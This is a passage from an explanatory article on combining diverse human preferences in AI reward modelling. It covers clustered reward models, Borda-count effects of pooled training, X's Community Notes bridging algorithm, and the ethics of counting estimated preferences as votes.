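2. Place K reward models on top of that network.
3. Assign each person to the reward model that best explains their labels.
4. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its own group, giving everyone else's labels a small weight so that a tiny group doesn't produce an erratic model.
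5. Repeat the third and fourth steps, then train one robot controller for each reward model.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots, with 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. They measured average satisfaction, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With three or five groups, PREC did better on all three measures than a single pooled controller or a separate one for each user. The advantage largely remained when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

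However, a program generated all the labels. It scored each clip by a weighted sum of three features, so the users' score table had rank three at most. A model with three shared components could represent those scores exactly, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison. Their results support pooling data from similar people, but don't show that grouping people works better than giving each person their own weights on shared components.

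Groups also become inefficient when people differ in many independent ways. If people's weights on one taste are spread evenly from −1 to 1, three groups capture 89% of the variation that a single model would ignore. With six independent tastes, dividing each into three levels takes 3⁶ = 729 models, while a low-rank model needs six weights per person. A few groups work well if people differ in only one or two ways, or if their tastes fall into clusters.

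### One reply for everyone

If Ana, Ben and Chloe must all receive the same reply, the best choice depends on how developers combine their scores:

| | Brief reply | Balanced reply | Formal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| People who prefer it to the brief reply | – | 1 (and 1 tie) | 2 |
| People who prefer it to the balanced reply | 1 (and 1 tie) | – | 2 |

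The brief reply has the highest average. The balanced reply is best for the worst-off person, and it is the only one that nobody likes less than the default. The formal reply wins a majority against each alternative, because Ben and Chloe both prefer it. This disagreement isn't caused by estimation error, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

Choosing by the average or the lowest score also requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, which their choices alone don't show. Relying on strength gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ben answered as though his preferences were twice as strong, his scores would double and his favourite, the formal reply, would have the highest average.

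The lowest score also depends on the default reply, because everyone's score for that reply is set to zero. Regret, which is how far a reply scores below a person's favourite, avoids this dependence. In the example, Ana's regret for the formal reply is 4 points, while nobody's regret for either of the other replies is more than 2.5. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest measuring regret for minority groups by comparing the shared model with the best model for each group.

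Pooled training also combines people's preferences by a rule, although developers may not realise they have chosen one. The best-fitting scores show why that rule is the Borda count, or average chance of winning, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. If developers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score, the fit is best when, for every response a,

```
Σ over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))  =  Σ over b of P(people prefer a to b)
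```

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts, and the right side is the actual number. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their win rates.

With Bradley-Terry choices, the win rates are 51.7% for the formal reply, 50.7% for the brief one and 47.6% for the balanced one, so a pooled model would rank the formal reply first. Suppose the developers add a near-copy of the balanced reply to the comparisons, and nobody's preferences change. Because the brief reply does better against the balanced one than the formal reply does, the brief reply's win rate rises to 51.7%, the formal reply's falls to 51.5%, and the pooled model ranks the brief reply first. The average, the lowest score and majority choice would give the same results as before.

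Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile positions in individual people's rankings. Once a response is at the top or bottom of someone's ranking, the strength of that person's feelings therefore makes little further difference. This harmed the low-income students in their Pell Grant example, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Pooled training still ranks responses by average reward when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses.

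Developers can apply a cautious rule even without knowing annotators' identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on HH, which mixes judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model predicts a range of scores for each response, and they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of that range. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, this model preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary pooled model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the pooled model.

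### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

The social network X already uses a low-rank model to make shared decisions. In its Community Notes system, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts user u's rating of note n as

```
rating(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)
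```

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i(u) is how generous the user is, and i(n) is how helpful the note is apart from viewpoint. The factors f(u) and f(n) place the user and the note on a line, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The table of predicted ratings has rank at most three.

Community Notes uses the product of the factors to discount one-sided support, whereas a recommender would use it to show people notes they agree with. Community Notes classifies each note by its intercept i(n). According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

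Suppose 90 users have a factor of 1 and 10 have a factor of −1, and both μ and the users' intercepts are zero. The 90 rate one note at 0.7 on average, and the 10 rate it at 0. The note's overall average is 0.63, but ignoring the small penalties in the fit, its intercept is 0.35, halfway between the two sides' averages. A second note averages 0.5 on each side. Its overall average is lower, but its intercept is 0.5, so only the second note passes the threshold. The size of each side doesn't matter as long as both supply enough ratings.

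The penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. The fit minimizes the error plus 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. If a thousand users with a factor of 1 rate a note at 0.9 and nobody else rates it, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.9 will match the ratings. The combination with the smallest penalty is an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.75. That intercept is too low for the note to be published, however many of these users like it.

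*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X has since added models for particular topics and groups, along with further checks on each note, but every model still places viewpoints on a single line. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X began testing a new way to combine scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Meta now has its own Community Notes feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta, *Community Notes*).

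Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough. They hid 2% of 55.7 million ratings and predicted them using different numbers of viewpoint dimensions:

| Viewpoint dimensions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |

The second dimension clearly helps, while the third adds almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, a second dimension still accounted for half of the variance in the notes' factors but didn't improve predictions, which confirms that variance alone is poor evidence of a real component. The result is also useful because evidence about rank rarely comes from many real people judging the same items. It may not apply to chatbots, because people could disagree about answers in more ways than they disagree about fact-checks.

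The first dimension resembles left and right in politics. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those nearest the neutral point on the second dimension and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second dimension wouldn't lead X to publish more of the furthest notes under its current rule, since their intercepts are low either way. But it would show that people at one end of that dimension find those notes helpful. X could then decide whether agreement across political lines is enough or whether notes must also appeal to people with different levels of trust in institutions.

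Agreement among raters is also not a reliable measure of accuracy. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a false rumour about vote counts on which raters reached no consensus, although county records contradicted it. ISD, which researches online extremism and disinformation, found that accurate notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. When helpful notes did appear, the median delay was more than 15 hours. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that rewarding agreement also pushes minority raters towards the majority's view, and proposes giving more weight to raters who have proved reliable.

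### Whether an estimated answer can count as a vote

Most cells in a completed preference table are estimates of what people would have answered. If developers count these estimates when choosing one reply for everyone, people can appear to support a decision they never saw. When an estimate is used only to personalize someone's replies, an error mainly affects that person, who can notice and correct it. An error in a joint decision also affects everyone else, and the person whose preference was wrongly estimated may never find out.

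Ignoring the empty cells also favors the people who happened to answer, because only their answers affect the decision. Estimating the missing answers can give some weight to people who answered other questions, much as pollsters reweight a sample that includes too few young people. But an estimated answer contains much less information than a real one.

Suppose a known taste divides 1,000 people 600 to 400, and on a new comparison each side has a leaning of 1 towards a different response. Each person's side is known, but the model has only ten answers from which to learn which response each side prefers. Each answer has a 73% chance of matching the preference of that person's side, so there is about a 7% chance that the model gets the two sides' preferences backwards. It would then predict a 600-to-400 majority for the less popular response. The errors don't cancel out across people, because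 all the estimates depend on the same ten answers.

Developers can measure this risk by fitting many tables that are plausible given the real answers, applying the decision rule to each, and reporting how often each response wins. If the winner often changes, they need more answers. Estimating the uncertainty of each cell separately isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the errors would all go in the same direction.

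Developers can also require a minimum number of real answers, including some from each group that the decision affects. Small communities may fall below this minimum. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 7.76% of Greek-script notes and 10.85% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, while the typical note overall had 37. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortfall came from a lack of raters. When a group falls below the minimum, developers should therefore look for more answers instead of leaving the group out.

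Someone who agreed to rate chatbot responses hasn't necessarily agreed to let a model answer for them in later decisions, and collecting more data doesn't change that. Developers could ask for that permission separately, show people their estimated answers, and let them correct or withdraw those estimates. To remove a person's influence completely, developers would have to refit the model as well as delete the person's row, because that person's answers also helped determine the shared components.

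Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend publishing each annotator's judgements instead of only the combined result. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest recording the disagreement alongside it, as courts do with dissenting opinions. If the decision is based on a completed table, the record should also distinguish the objections people made from those the model predicted.
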